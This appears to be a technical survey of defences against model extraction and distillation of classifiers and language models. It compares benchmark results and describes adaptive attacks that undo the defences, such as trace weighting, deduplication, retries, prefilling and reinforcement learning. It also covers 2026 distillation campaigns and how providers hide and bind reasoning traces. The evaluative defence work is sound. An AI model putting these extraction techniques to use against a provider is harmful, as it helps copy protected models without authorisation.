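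D-DAE, described in *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024), is closer to what an outsider could do. The attacker first infers from the pattern of the answers which defence the owner is using, then uses a generative network to restore the clean scores. The attacker trains this network on examples from their own small models, for which they have both the clean and the altered scores. The paper reports that the method improved copies' accuracy by up to 82.42% against four defences.

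Tang and colleagues tested both attacks with 50,000 real photographs as queries. For the results in the table, MAD could change the scores by an L1 distance of at most 1 and had to keep the top class unchanged.

| Data set | Copy, no defence | Copy under MAD, no adaptation | Copy under MAD, D-DAE | Copy under MAD, partial Bayes attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
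| Birds | 71.3% | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 59.4% | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% |

D-DAE recovered about half of the accuracy that the copied bird classifier had lost because of MAD, and most of what the copied Caltech256 classifier had lost. The partial Bayes attack recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. It also brought copies made under the reverse sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation to within one point of the accuracy of copies made without a defence, on all four data sets.

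D-DAE can also make a copy worse. Against the Adaptive Misinformation defence, it lowered the copied bird classifier's accuracy from 52.1% to 39.1%, so an attacker would need some test images to find out whether the copy made with D-DAE or the one made without it was better.

### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard to counter attackers who adapt to the defence. The owner returns altered scores, from which the attacker estimates the true ones. The owner wants this estimate to be as far from the true scores as possible, while keeping the returned scores within the perturbation budget and leaving the top class unchanged.

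The owner doesn't know how the attacker will calculate ỹ, and the two variants of ModelGuard deal with this differently.

ModelGuard-W assumes a weak attacker who trains on the returned scores almost unchanged. It solves a linear programme that minimises Σᵢ ŷᵢ log yᵢ, which in effect moves probability from the most likely class to the least likely. For the image from the opening example, with true scores of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and a budget of 0.5, it returns (0.45, 0.20, 0.35), the same answer as GRAD² in the earlier calculation.

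An attacker who knows the rule can reverse it. The defence must have moved 0.25 from class A to another class. Class B has only 0.20, so the 0.25 must have gone to class C. The true scores were therefore (0.70, 0.20, 0.10).

ModelGuard-S prevents this by giving many different true answers the same altered one. Its justification is a limit on how well any method can recover the scores. For one answer with C classes,

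average ‖ỹ − y‖² ≥ (C / 2πe) · exp(2h(y|ŷ) / C)

where h(y|ŷ) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the true scores that remains once the attacker has seen the returned ones. The more uncertainty the owner preserves, the larger the error that even an ideal attacker must make. Preserving it is equivalent to minimising the mutual information between y and ŷ. The theorem limits how precisely an attacker can recover the scores but does not limit the accuracy of the copy, which can still learn from the intact top class.

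The owner keeps an ordered list of representative score vectors for each top class. The service returns the first vector on the list for the input's top class whose distance from the true scores is within the budget. If there is none, it returns the true scores and adds them to the end of the list.

| True scores | Distance from first vector | Returned scores |
|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | – | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), now first on the list |
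| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.4 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.6 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), now second on the list |

If the second image arrives again, the new vector is closer to its true scores, but the service still returns the first vector. A service that always chose the closest vector would change its answer, and the attacker could infer from the change that the true scores lie near the border between the two vectors. Tang and colleagues tested that alternative by sending 50,000 queries twice. Between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the data set, and averaging the old and new answers reduced the attacker's error on those queries by 31% to 46%.

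The next table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any of their attacks produced against each defence. All the defences leave the top class unchanged except Adaptive Misinformation, which lowered customers' accuracy by up to 1.5 points. Adaptive Misinformation and returning only labels are not subject to the distance limit of about 1, and both change some scores by nearly the maximum of 2.

| Defence | Caltech256 | Birds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
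|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 82.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| MAD | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 82.8% | 71.6% | 65.6% | 87.1% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 81.8% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.8% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 85.4% |
| Labels only | 75.8% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 86.2% |

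ModelGuard-W shows how misleading a test can be when the attacker doesn't adapt. In that kind of test, it was the strongest defence on all four data sets and held the copy of the bird model to 32.1%. The copy reached 49.1% when the attacker simply switched to using labels, and 67.7% with the partial Bayes attack.

ModelGuard-S resisted attack much better, but the table slightly overstates its protection. The best attack on the labels-only service averaged the labels of several altered versions of each image. ModelGuard-S returns the same labels, so an attacker could ignore its scores and use the same attack. Its figures should therefore be at least 75.8% on Caltech256, 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and 86.2% on CIFAR-10. By these figures, it protects no better than returning labels alone, as expected from the general argument about defences that leave the top answer intact.

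ModelGuard-S has the advantage of still giving customers usable scores. Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could use the top score to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, measuring how often a familiar image scored higher than an unfamiliar one. Labels alone give 50%. ModelGuard-S kept the figure at 80% or more for budgets up to 0.75, and mostly above 70% for budgets up to 1.5. It also added little to the response time, unlike MAD and ModelGuard-W.

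### Choosing which traces to learn from

Someone copying a language model has no scores to recover, but can choose which collected answers to learn from. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model this as a game. The owner first chooses how to alter the model's answers, staying within a fixed KL divergence from the original model so that customers still get good answers. The attacker then decides how much weight to give each answer in training. A second divergence limit restricts this weighting, because the attacker can favour some answers over others but can't invent better ones.

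Each answer y to a prompt x has a value v(x, y), which measures how much training on it helps the copy. The attacker wants the average value to be high and the owner wants it to be low. Allouah and colleagues prove that the best reply to a fixed opponent has the same form on both sides:

attacker's weight ∝ released probability × exp(η v)

owner's released probability ∝ original probability × exp(−λ v)

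The divergence limits determine η and λ. When η is 0.5, an answer with a value of 4 counts about seven times as much as an equally probable answer with a value of 0.

The attacker estimates an answer's value by checking whether a small training step on it would also make the copy better at a separate set of examples. In antidistillation sampling, the owner's formula uses nearly the same measure, calculated on a stand-in for the copy. The method damages some traces far more than others. One repeated the word "raiding" over and over, while others remained clear and correct. An attacker who gives more weight to the clear traces avoids much of the damage.

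The experiments used the same protected model, stand-in and copy as the original work on antidistillation sampling. The last column gives the time to generate text, relative to the undefended model. Product-of-Experts, explained below, is the researchers' own defence.

| Test and defence | Protected model | Ordinary copy | Adapted copy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
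| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 |

Weighting the traces made almost no difference when there was no defence, so the gains come from undoing the defences. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered an ordinary copy's accuracy by 23 points and an adapted copy's by only five, the same drop that customers saw. Discarding traces with foreign characters or long runs of a repeated token was much less effective. In a separate run, it raised the ordinary copy's accuracy by about three points under antidistillation sampling and five under Product-of-Experts.

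Product-of-Experts uses a cheaper measure of value, the gap between the log-probabilities that the protected model and the stand-in give to the same text. With this measure, the owner's formula simplifies to

released probability ∝ (protected model's probability)^(1−γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

which the service applies to each token. Suppose the protected model prefers token A to token B by 80% to 20%, and the stand-in prefers B by the same margin. At γ = 0.65, the setting used for GSM8K, the released probabilities are about 40% for A and 60% for B. The defence thus suppresses the choices in which the protected model is furthest ahead of the smaller one, and needs no gradients.

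The defence lowered the GSM8K score of the attacker's adapted copy by seven points and the score customers get by about six. A language model rated the defence's traces as easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling, and the model's ratings broadly agreed with human ratings of 30 traces. Neither defence lowers the attacker's score much more than it lowers customers' scores.

Allouah and colleagues also examined the training data that Ma and colleagues released for their trace-rewriting defence. On GSM8K, rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to two, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. That would explain why copies learned so little from them. Customers would also get hardly any reasoning to check, which is hard to reconcile with the high readability scores that Ma and colleagues reported.

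### More queries and further training

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the same three models on 5,231 GSM8K questions, at strengths that left the protected model at least 70% accurate. They first deleted repeated passages from the traces, which takes no extra queries. This alone raised the copies' accuracy well above the original results. At the higher strengths, copies trained on the unedited traces had been less accurate than the small model before distillation, but after the deletions, copies were more accurate than that model at every strength tested.

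In a further test, the attacker could ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, copies made at the three mildest of the five defence strengths almost matched copies made without a defence. Some APIs let customers supply the opening of the model's answer. Supplying a single opening word added about five more points, and with enough queries it brought copies close to full recovery at every strength.

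A limit on queries may not prevent this, because a defence that makes answers worse also makes honest customers ask again. If the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a customer needs about 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer. Libon and colleagues argue that a test should allow the attacker at least as many queries as such a customer would need, which they call the matched-utility budget. At the higher defence strengths, this allowance was enough to restore the copy almost completely.

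An attacker can also keep training the copy after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a serious competitor would do so anyway, because distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave better models than either method alone. Distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning made it solve them more reliably.

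In one test, researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on traces altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths. These settings lowered the protected model's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. All three made the copy worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the copies from the two milder settings were almost as accurate as one made from unaltered traces, and more accurate than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the copy, and it left the protected model of little use.

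The same happened when the owner showed only summaries of the reasoning. In tests with an open model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, copies trained on reconstructed traces did about as well after reinforcement learning as copies trained on the full traces. All these experiments involved mathematics and copies with at most three billion parameters.

Some adaptations fail. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a defence that changes the style of traces, and reports that automatically paraphrasing them did not restore the copies' accuracy.

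### What adaptation requires of the attacker

The attacks differ most in how much the attacker must know. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who can reproduce the owner's distortion exactly, which for MAD would require the owner's stand-in model. An owner could prevent this by generating the distortion with a secret key. Liu and colleagues' benchmark of defences for language models assumes that attackers know neither the keys nor the detection thresholds, and never see the undefended answers. But an attacker can delete repetitions or give clear traces more weight without knowing which defence is in use, so secrecy offers little protection against those methods.

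The attacker's data can affect a copy's accuracy more than the defence does. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a copy of an undefended bird classifier reached 71.3% accuracy when the attacker had 50,000 real photographs, but only 28.5% with synthetic images generated from 1,000 real ones. No defence lowered the copy's accuracy that far when the attacker had the 50,000 photographs and used the best available method. Attackers on language models also need reference data. Retrying wrong answers requires knowing the right ones, which GSM8K supplies for its training questions, and weighting traces requires separate examples of good work. An attacker who wants to copy a model's essays or legal advice would find both harder to get.

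An attacker can average out random noise by repeating queries, but extra queries cost money, and a model's owner can try to control how much the attacker must spend. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add fresh Gaussian noise to a classifier's logits and choose its strength according to how many queries an attacker would need to recover the clean values for each input. Averaging reduces the typical error only in proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 queries per image, or five million for 50,000 images. An attacker who wants only the top class would need far fewer queries, since a few repeats are enough when one class scores well above the others.

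The model's owner cannot control what attackers do on their own computers. Deleting repetitions takes almost no computation, and weighting traces adds some to training. Reinforcement learning is far more expensive, but a competitor who had planned to use it from the start can overcome the defence this way at no extra cost.

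## Comparisons of many defences under one protocol

An owner can't choose a defence by ranking the results in the inventors' papers, because those results start from different baselines. Copies of undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers were 79.55% accurate in *Isolation and Induction*, 82.0% in tests by Khaled and colleagues, and 91.0% in tests by Mazeika and colleagues. That range of more than 11 points is larger than the drop in copy accuracy that most defences caused on that data set. Baselines also differ in tests on language models. Savani and colleagues and Dao and colleagues used the same protected model and the same small model for the copy, yet their copies made without a defence scored 65% and 57.5% on GSM8K.

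Some attackers are also better than others. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues compared their own attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with published ones. An earlier team had used CIFAR-10's own training images and received only labels, and its copy was 58.95% accurate after 8,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 90.22% with the same kind of data and 5,000 queries. A defence that held the copy to 59% would therefore greatly reduce the success of the better attack but have no effect on the weaker one.

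Researchers also report an attack's success in different ways. In the original work on the Knockoff attack, one copy was 76.2% accurate and the protected model 78.8%, so the result could be reported as 76.2% or as 97% of the protected model's accuracy. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues found that many papers left out the number of queries or the size of the protected model. They later proposed a standard way of comparing attacks on image classifiers.

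### An early table of attacks and defences

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues includes a table that pairs 19 attacks with 15 proactive defences. For each pair, they recorded whether other papers had reported that the defence worked, had a limited effect (less than 5%) or failed. They ran no experiments for the table themselves.

Only about 40 of the 285 cells have an entry, and some of those are untested claims or guesses. The single entry for GRAD² comes from its inventors. MAD's inventors reported both of its experimental successes, and researchers presenting a new attack reported both failures. One cell has conflicting entries. The inventors of the Knockoff attack found that returning only labels had a limited effect on it, whereas Atli and colleagues found that this defence worked.

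Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the result of a comparison can depend on who runs it, because researchers know their own method best and put more effort into it. They also marked a defence as broken if it failed on a single data set, which hides large differences between tasks.

The table is now mainly of historical interest. It predates all the defences for reasoning traces covered here, and Oliynyk and colleagues noted that researchers had seldom tested defences against attackers who adapt.

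### Image classifiers that return only labels

Two years later, in *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with accuracies of 91.76%, 93.61% and 97.14%, and copied them using only labels. The table shows how accurate the copies of the 93.61% classifier were when it had no defence. The copies started from public pre-trained weights.

| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
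|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 82.31% | 92.01% | 95.29% |
| Other photographs of the same ten classes | 71.32% | 84.83% | 89.43% |
| Images from a generator | 66.06% | 73.72% | 77.10% |

With the original training images, the copy ended up more accurate than the classifier it came from, probably because of its pre-trained weights.

A service that returns only labels has no scores to distort, so a defence has to change some of the labels, and most changes give an honest customer a wrong answer. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore limited the two defences they tested to changing about 1% of labels. Grana's method adds noise to the customer's input before the model classifies it. Cao and Gong's region-based classifier, designed to resist deceptive images, returns the most common label among points close to the input. In most cases, the copies lost no more than 1%. This is unsurprising,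 since an attacker who sends 45,000 queries would still get about 44,550 unaltered labels. The choice of images affected the copies far more than the defences did.

Oliynyk and colleagues also tested the advice to train a model from scratch, and found that it made the model easier to copy when the attacker trained from scratch too. A copy trained this way using generated images agreed with a classifier trained from scratch on 68.34% of test images, and with a pre-trained classifier of the same design on 51.01%.

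They conclude that no current proactive defence can protect an image classifier from an attacker who uses only labels. This goes well beyond their evidence, which covers two lightly applied defences on one data set. They did not test MAD, GRAD² or any other method that alters scores. Methods that leave the top class intact can't affect this attacker anyway, but others, such as Adaptive Misinformation at its strongest setting, change many more labels and do more damage. The conclusion is therefore sound for owners who will accept very few wrong labels, and less certain for others. It also matters less for tasks with many classes, such as the 200 bird species, where an attacker limited to labels already gets a much poorer copy.

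### Three language-model defences on matched answers

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a benchmark of ten defences for language models that return only text. Seven try to detect extraction or prove it afterwards. The other three are antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting.

The protected model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and each copy began as Qwen2.5-7B. For each attack, the researchers collected ordinary and protected answers to the same 1,000 queries. They trained a fresh copy on each set with identical settings, so the answers were the only deliberate difference.

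Capability was the average accuracy on six tests of science, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. Fidelity was the similarity in meaning between the copy's and the protected model's responses to 3,000 other prompts, measured with BERTScore. On the scale used, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0.

The benchmark includes six attacks, but the results for these three defences cover only three of them:

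- SeqKD trains the copy to reproduce the protected model's answers to a fixed set of queries.
- QEDKS starts from three questions, expands them with templates and follow-up questions, and trains the copy on the answers.
- SODA takes the SeqKD copy and trains it further on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the protected model's answer to its own.

The first row of the table gives the scores of copies trained on ordinary answers. The other rows give the change in score for copies trained on protected answers. Changes in capability are in percentage points.

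| Defence | SeqKD capability | SeqKD fidelity | QEDKS capability | QEDKS fidelity | SODA capability | SODA fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.62% | −0.019 | 63.34% | 0.142 | 57.68% | 0.043 |
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.83 | −0.025 | −3.51 | −0.216 | +0.58 | −0.002 |
| DOGe | −1.07 | −0.023 | +0.43 | +0.038 | −0.20 | 0.000 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.34 | −0.005 | −0.78 | −0.052 | −0.59 | −0.006 |

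Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had a substantial effect. DOGe slightly improved the QEDKS copy. Trace rewriting lowered every score by less than one point of capability.

Many of these changes could be chance. Liu and colleagues also trained copies on watermarked answers, which aren't meant to affect capability, but the copies' capability still changed by up to 0.69 points. The researchers do not report repeated runs.

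### Why the attack matters

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each attack uses the text. SeqKD trains the copy to make every token of an altered answer more likely, including the misleading ones. SODA trains the copy to prefer one answer over another, so the copy learns from the differences between them. The copy has already been trained on the altered text when SODA begins, so both answers may share the same quirks. If both open with the same pointless aside, learning to prefer one teaches the copy little about asides.

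SeqKD also trains the copy less than QEDKS does. With the published settings, SeqKD adjusts the copy's weights only about 31 times, while QEDKS adjusts them about 125 times with a learning rate (the size of each step) ten times as high. More training can make a copy learn more from bad answers as well as good ones. Even without a defence, the SeqKD copy had hardly begun to imitate the protected model (its fidelity was −0.019), so a defence had little imitation to prevent.

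In a real QEDKS attack, an altered answer could also lead to a worse follow-up query. The benchmark leaves out this effect because it uses the same queries with and without a defence.

The results are far smaller than those the inventors reported, probably in large part because the tasks differ. The inventors tested mainly on mathematical reasoning, where the copy can learn a method from a trace. In Liu and colleagues' pool of queries, 80% are general requests to a chatbot and only about 6% come from mathematics collections. Of the six capability tests, only GSM8K requires the copy to write out its reasoning. The other five are multiple choice, and the researchers score them by comparing the probabilities the copy gives to the options. If a defence cut the GSM8K score by 12 points and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by two points.

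The average may also be insensitive to the quality of the training data. In a separate test with Llama models and no defence, SeqKD copies scored 60.70% after 100 queries and 60.54% after 10,000. Since a hundred times as many good answers didn't raise the score, degrading the answers is unlikely to lower it much.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these defences do little to protect everyday answers against an attacker who sends 1,000 queries. It provides much less evidence about mathematics. Liu and colleagues also did not measure how much the defences harm honest users.

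Their results are still useful for DOGe, which has had few outside tests. Ma and colleagues also tested DOGe and antidistillation sampling, but for comparison with their own method, trace rewriting. Allouah and colleagues point out that the original evaluation of DOGe did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### What cleaning the answers costs the attacker

An attacker who suspects that a service has altered its answers might rewrite them before training. Liu and colleagues tested whether watermarks would survive in the copy if the answers were first paraphrased by a program called DIPPER or machine-translated from English into French and back. They did not try either method on antidistillation sampling, DOGe or trace rewriting. According to the paper, these experiments used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the protected model and one with 8 billion as the copy.

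| Training answers | Copy's capability | Copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked, three methods | 56.3% to 60.3% | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| The same, paraphrased | 56.1% to 56.7% | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| The same, translated and back | 48.6% to 51.1% | 0.04 to 0.09 |

Paraphrasing lowered capability by up to 3.6 points, and translation by 5 to 11. In this benchmark, an attacker who translated every answer as a precaution would therefore lose more capability than any of the three defences removed, although the comparison is across different models. Paraphrasing can do damage of its own even if it undoes some of the defence's damage, which may also help explain why DIPPER failed to restore copies made from stylistically altered traces in *Antidistillation is Cheap*.

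An attacker can avoid that damage by asking again and keeping the best answer. Hartman and colleagues tested an attacker who sends each mathematics problem four times and trains on one of the responses. Against antidistillation sampling, the attacker kept the shortest response that was neither cut off nor mostly repetition. This raised the share of correct training traces from 36.6% to 71.8%, and the copy's score on MATH from 5.8% to 9.2%. The attacker paid for four times as many queries, and the copy still learned poorly at this strong setting of the defence.

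### Rewording, wrong answers and hidden reasoning

Bo Jiang's *DistillGuard* tests simpler changes to a language model's answers and also measures how much they harm the service customers receive. The protected model was Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode switched off, and each copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang collected answers to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. He then applied every defence to the same stored answers and trained every copy on the altered answers in the same way.

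The nine defence settings were of four kinds. Three used a second model to paraphrase the answers, each at a different strength. Three deliberately gave wrong answers, to 5%, 15% or 30% of prompts. Two cut answers off, one after 512 tokens and the other after 1,024. The last removed the reasoning and returned only the result.

The table gives scores on 500 competition mathematics problems and 164 programming problems. The "Customers" columns give the accuracy of the service's altered answers, calculated from the proportional losses that Jiang reports.

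| Change to the answers | Mathematics: customers | Mathematics: copy | Programming: customers | Programming: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Light paraphrase | 78.4% | 66.0% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 72.2% | 69.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| 5% wrong answers | 75.4% | 66.6% | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| 30% wrong answers | 60.0% | 66.6% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 75.2% | 67.4% | 98.8% | 89.0% |
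| Cut at 512 tokens | 68.2% | 64.4% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Reasoning removed | 12.6% | 31.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly hurt a copy, and it did so only in mathematics. With tests of this size, each copy's score has a standard error of about two points, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. Several defences hurt customers more than the attacker. When the service gave 30% wrong answers, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 18 points and the copy's fell by about one, which left the copy more accurate than the service.

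Jiang also had a language model rate conversations out of ten. Making 30% of the original model's answers wrong lowered the copy's rating from 8.20 to 7.63, the largest effect of any defence on this test. The judge was the same model that the copy started from, so it may have favoured the copy's style.

Programming was hard to protect because the code itself contains the method, so an attacker who receives a working function without comments still has a complete example to learn from. Much of the code that the protected model was meant to get wrong also passed the tests.

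The 12.6% figure needs careful interpretation. In Jiang's design, the model writes a complete answer before the service removes the reasoning, so removing only the reasoning should have left customers' accuracy at 78.4%. The fall suggests that the removal often lost or garbled the final result, although Jiang treats it as an unavoidable consequence of hiding the reasoning. Because the copy was trained on the same damaged answers, its fall to 31.4% may also exaggerate the effect of hiding reasoning. Jiang reports that this copy was substantially worse than the small model had been before distillation.

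*DistillGuard* gives no scores for that small model, so it is unclear how much the other copies gained from the protected model, and therefore how much a defence could have removed. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family, and only an attacker who used every answer as received.

Paraphrasing failed and Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting succeeded, but the two methods changed the text to different degrees. Jiang told the paraphraser to keep the answers correct and preserve their content, whereas Ma and colleagues' rewriter left only a few words of most GSM8K traces. Both results suggest that copies learn mathematics from the working, and that rewording gives little protection if it leaves the working intact.

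### The methods side by side

The next table collects figures from this and earlier sections. They come from different experiments, so they are more useful for comparing an inventor's result with a later test of the same method than for ranking the methods. Where two scores are joined by an arrow, the first is the copy's score without the defence and the second is its score with it. Scores are accuracies unless the table gives another measure. "Untested" means that no work covered here reports such a test.

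| Method | What it changes | Cost to honest users | Inventors' result | Independent or adaptive test | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Removes the scores | No measure of confidence | Up to 100 times as many queries | Tang and colleagues: birds, 71.3% → 53.3% | The attacker needs the scores |
| Boundary noise | Labels near the boundary | 10% to 20% of labels wrong in one test | Fidelity of 62% to 80% | Yan and colleagues: above 80%, with weaker noise | Repeating a query reveals nothing new |
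| MAD | All scores | Two points of accuracy on birds; distorted scores | Birds, 65.1% → 41.9% | Tang and colleagues: birds, 71.3% → 71.2% | The attacker trusts the scores |
| GRAD² | All scores | One point of accuracy; distorted scores | CIFAR-10, 91.0% → 83.6% | Khaled and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 82.0% → 78.4% | The owner can train on the attacker's queries first |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Answers to unfamiliar inputs | Seven points of accuracy on flowers | Flowers, copy held to 14.3% | Tang and colleagues: birds, 71.3% → 71.6% | The attacker's inputs look unusual |
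| ModelGuard-S | All scores | Less exact scores, same labels | Birds, 71.3% → 55.6% against adaptive attacks | Untested by others | Labels alone make a poor copy |
| Nasty teacher | Weights | Up to 2.6 points of accuracy | CIFAR-100, 73.11% → 3.45% | Jandial and colleagues: 72.75% → 71.06% | The attacker uses ordinary distillation |
| HoneypotNet | Final layer | Not measured directly | Less than five points lost; hidden trigger usually works | Untested | The owner can query the copy |
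| DOGe | Final layer | Little accuracy; stranger reasoning | Loss of 9 to 39 points | Liu and colleagues: −1.1 to +0.4 points | Text that confuses the stand-in confuses the copy |
| Parasitic layers | Adds layers | Up to 2.5 points of accuracy; more computation | Effect on extraction untested | Untested | The attacker calculates weights |
| Antidistillation sampling | Choice of words | One point on GSM8K at a mild setting | GSM8K, 65% → 56% | Allouah and colleagues: 57% → 52%, and customers lose five points | The attacker uses all the answers equally |
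| Trace rewriting | Finished trace | 0.2 points of accuracy; often little reasoning left | GSM8K, 54.5% → 19.9% | Liu and colleagues: −0.8 to −0.3 points | Customers can manage without the full working |
| TraceGuard | Finished trace | Same answers, gaps in the reasoning | MATH, 20.9% → 15.8% | Untested by others | The model writes words such as "Wait" |
| Hidden reasoning | Removes the trace | No reasoning to check | GSM8K, 57.7% → 5.2% in Ma and colleagues' test | *DistillGuard*: mathematics, 67.8% → 31.4% | The copy needs to see the working |

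## What AI companies have deployed and what they report

Hiding the model's reasoning is the one method compared above that AI companies openly say they use. By 2025, commercial APIs typically returned the final answer with only a short summary of the reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added measures to keep customers from recovering the full reasoning, and both have published figures on how well these measures work.

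### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. The total is about 1,600 times the 10,000 prompts used in *DistillGuard*, one of the larger experiments described earlier. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a small business might send, so a limit on each account's queries would have done little to stop them.

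In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies name the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and state that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They report that the distillers' software switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and that the distillers run quality checks on what they collect "to detect defensive countermeasures". An owner who alters answers should therefore expect these attackers to look for the alterations, so tests against adaptive attackers are a better guide to such campaigns than the inventors' own results.

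The companies respond partly by closing accounts and monitoring traffic. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Bans limit who receives answers without changing the answers themselves. The changes described next affect what a caller receives or what the model can read when it prepares a reply.

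### Summaries in place of full traces

*Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies with reasoning models typically hide the full reasoning from users. Customers still get the same answer, but attackers have to train on a summary or on the answer alone.

Both companies have tested how much this matters by training copies, which they call students, on each kind of text. These experiments are the most direct evidence they have published because they measure the copies themselves.

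Anthropic used reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. 许 reports that a copy trained on the full traces solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, and a copy trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%. The gap of 8.6 points is 43 problems. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance in which problems were chosen is unlikely to explain the gap.

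It is harder to say how much of the attacker's benefit the summaries removed, because the paper does not give the student's score before distillation. If that score was 60%, full traces added 20.4 points and summaries added 11.8, more than half as much. If it was 70%, full traces added 10.4 points and summaries added only 1.8.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes OpenAI's experiment on coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one group of student models on exact reasoning traces and another on high-level summaries, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The students trained on exact traces still did better. O'Shei gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

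This result seems to conflict with the finding by Javaheri and colleagues, whose copies did about as well without the full traces after reinforcement learning. But those copies learned from reconstructed traces, whereas the companies' students, as O'Shei and 许 describe them, learned directly from the summaries. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaves enough information to reconstruct a rough trace. The companies' experiments don't rule that out, because their students didn't first reconstruct traces from the summaries, as an adaptive attacker could.

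Hiding a model's reasoning trace also offers limited protection because a model that can explain its answers to honest customers can explain them to an attacker. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Such an explanation may be useful training data even if it differs from the original trace.

### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

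OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that, before the 2026 changes, outsiders extracted hidden reasoning from live services by manipulating their exchanges with the models.

Anthropic's API gives a customer's program Claude's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, as a "thinking block" that the program can store and return but can't read. The program has to return it because each request must contain the whole conversation, including the reasoning Claude needs to continue. For example, a program might ask Claude to repair some software. Claude reasons that the fault lies in one of two files and asks the program to run a test on the first. When the program sends back the result, it also sends the earlier reasoning, which records what the test was for.

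Encryption alone is not enough, because the model has to read the block, and a caller who edits the messages around it can influence what the model does with the contents. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that preceded it when the model wrote it. If anything differs, the API returns an error. A developer can choose to have the block removed instead, and Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning. The model does not see the old reasoning together with an altered conversation in either case.

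Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

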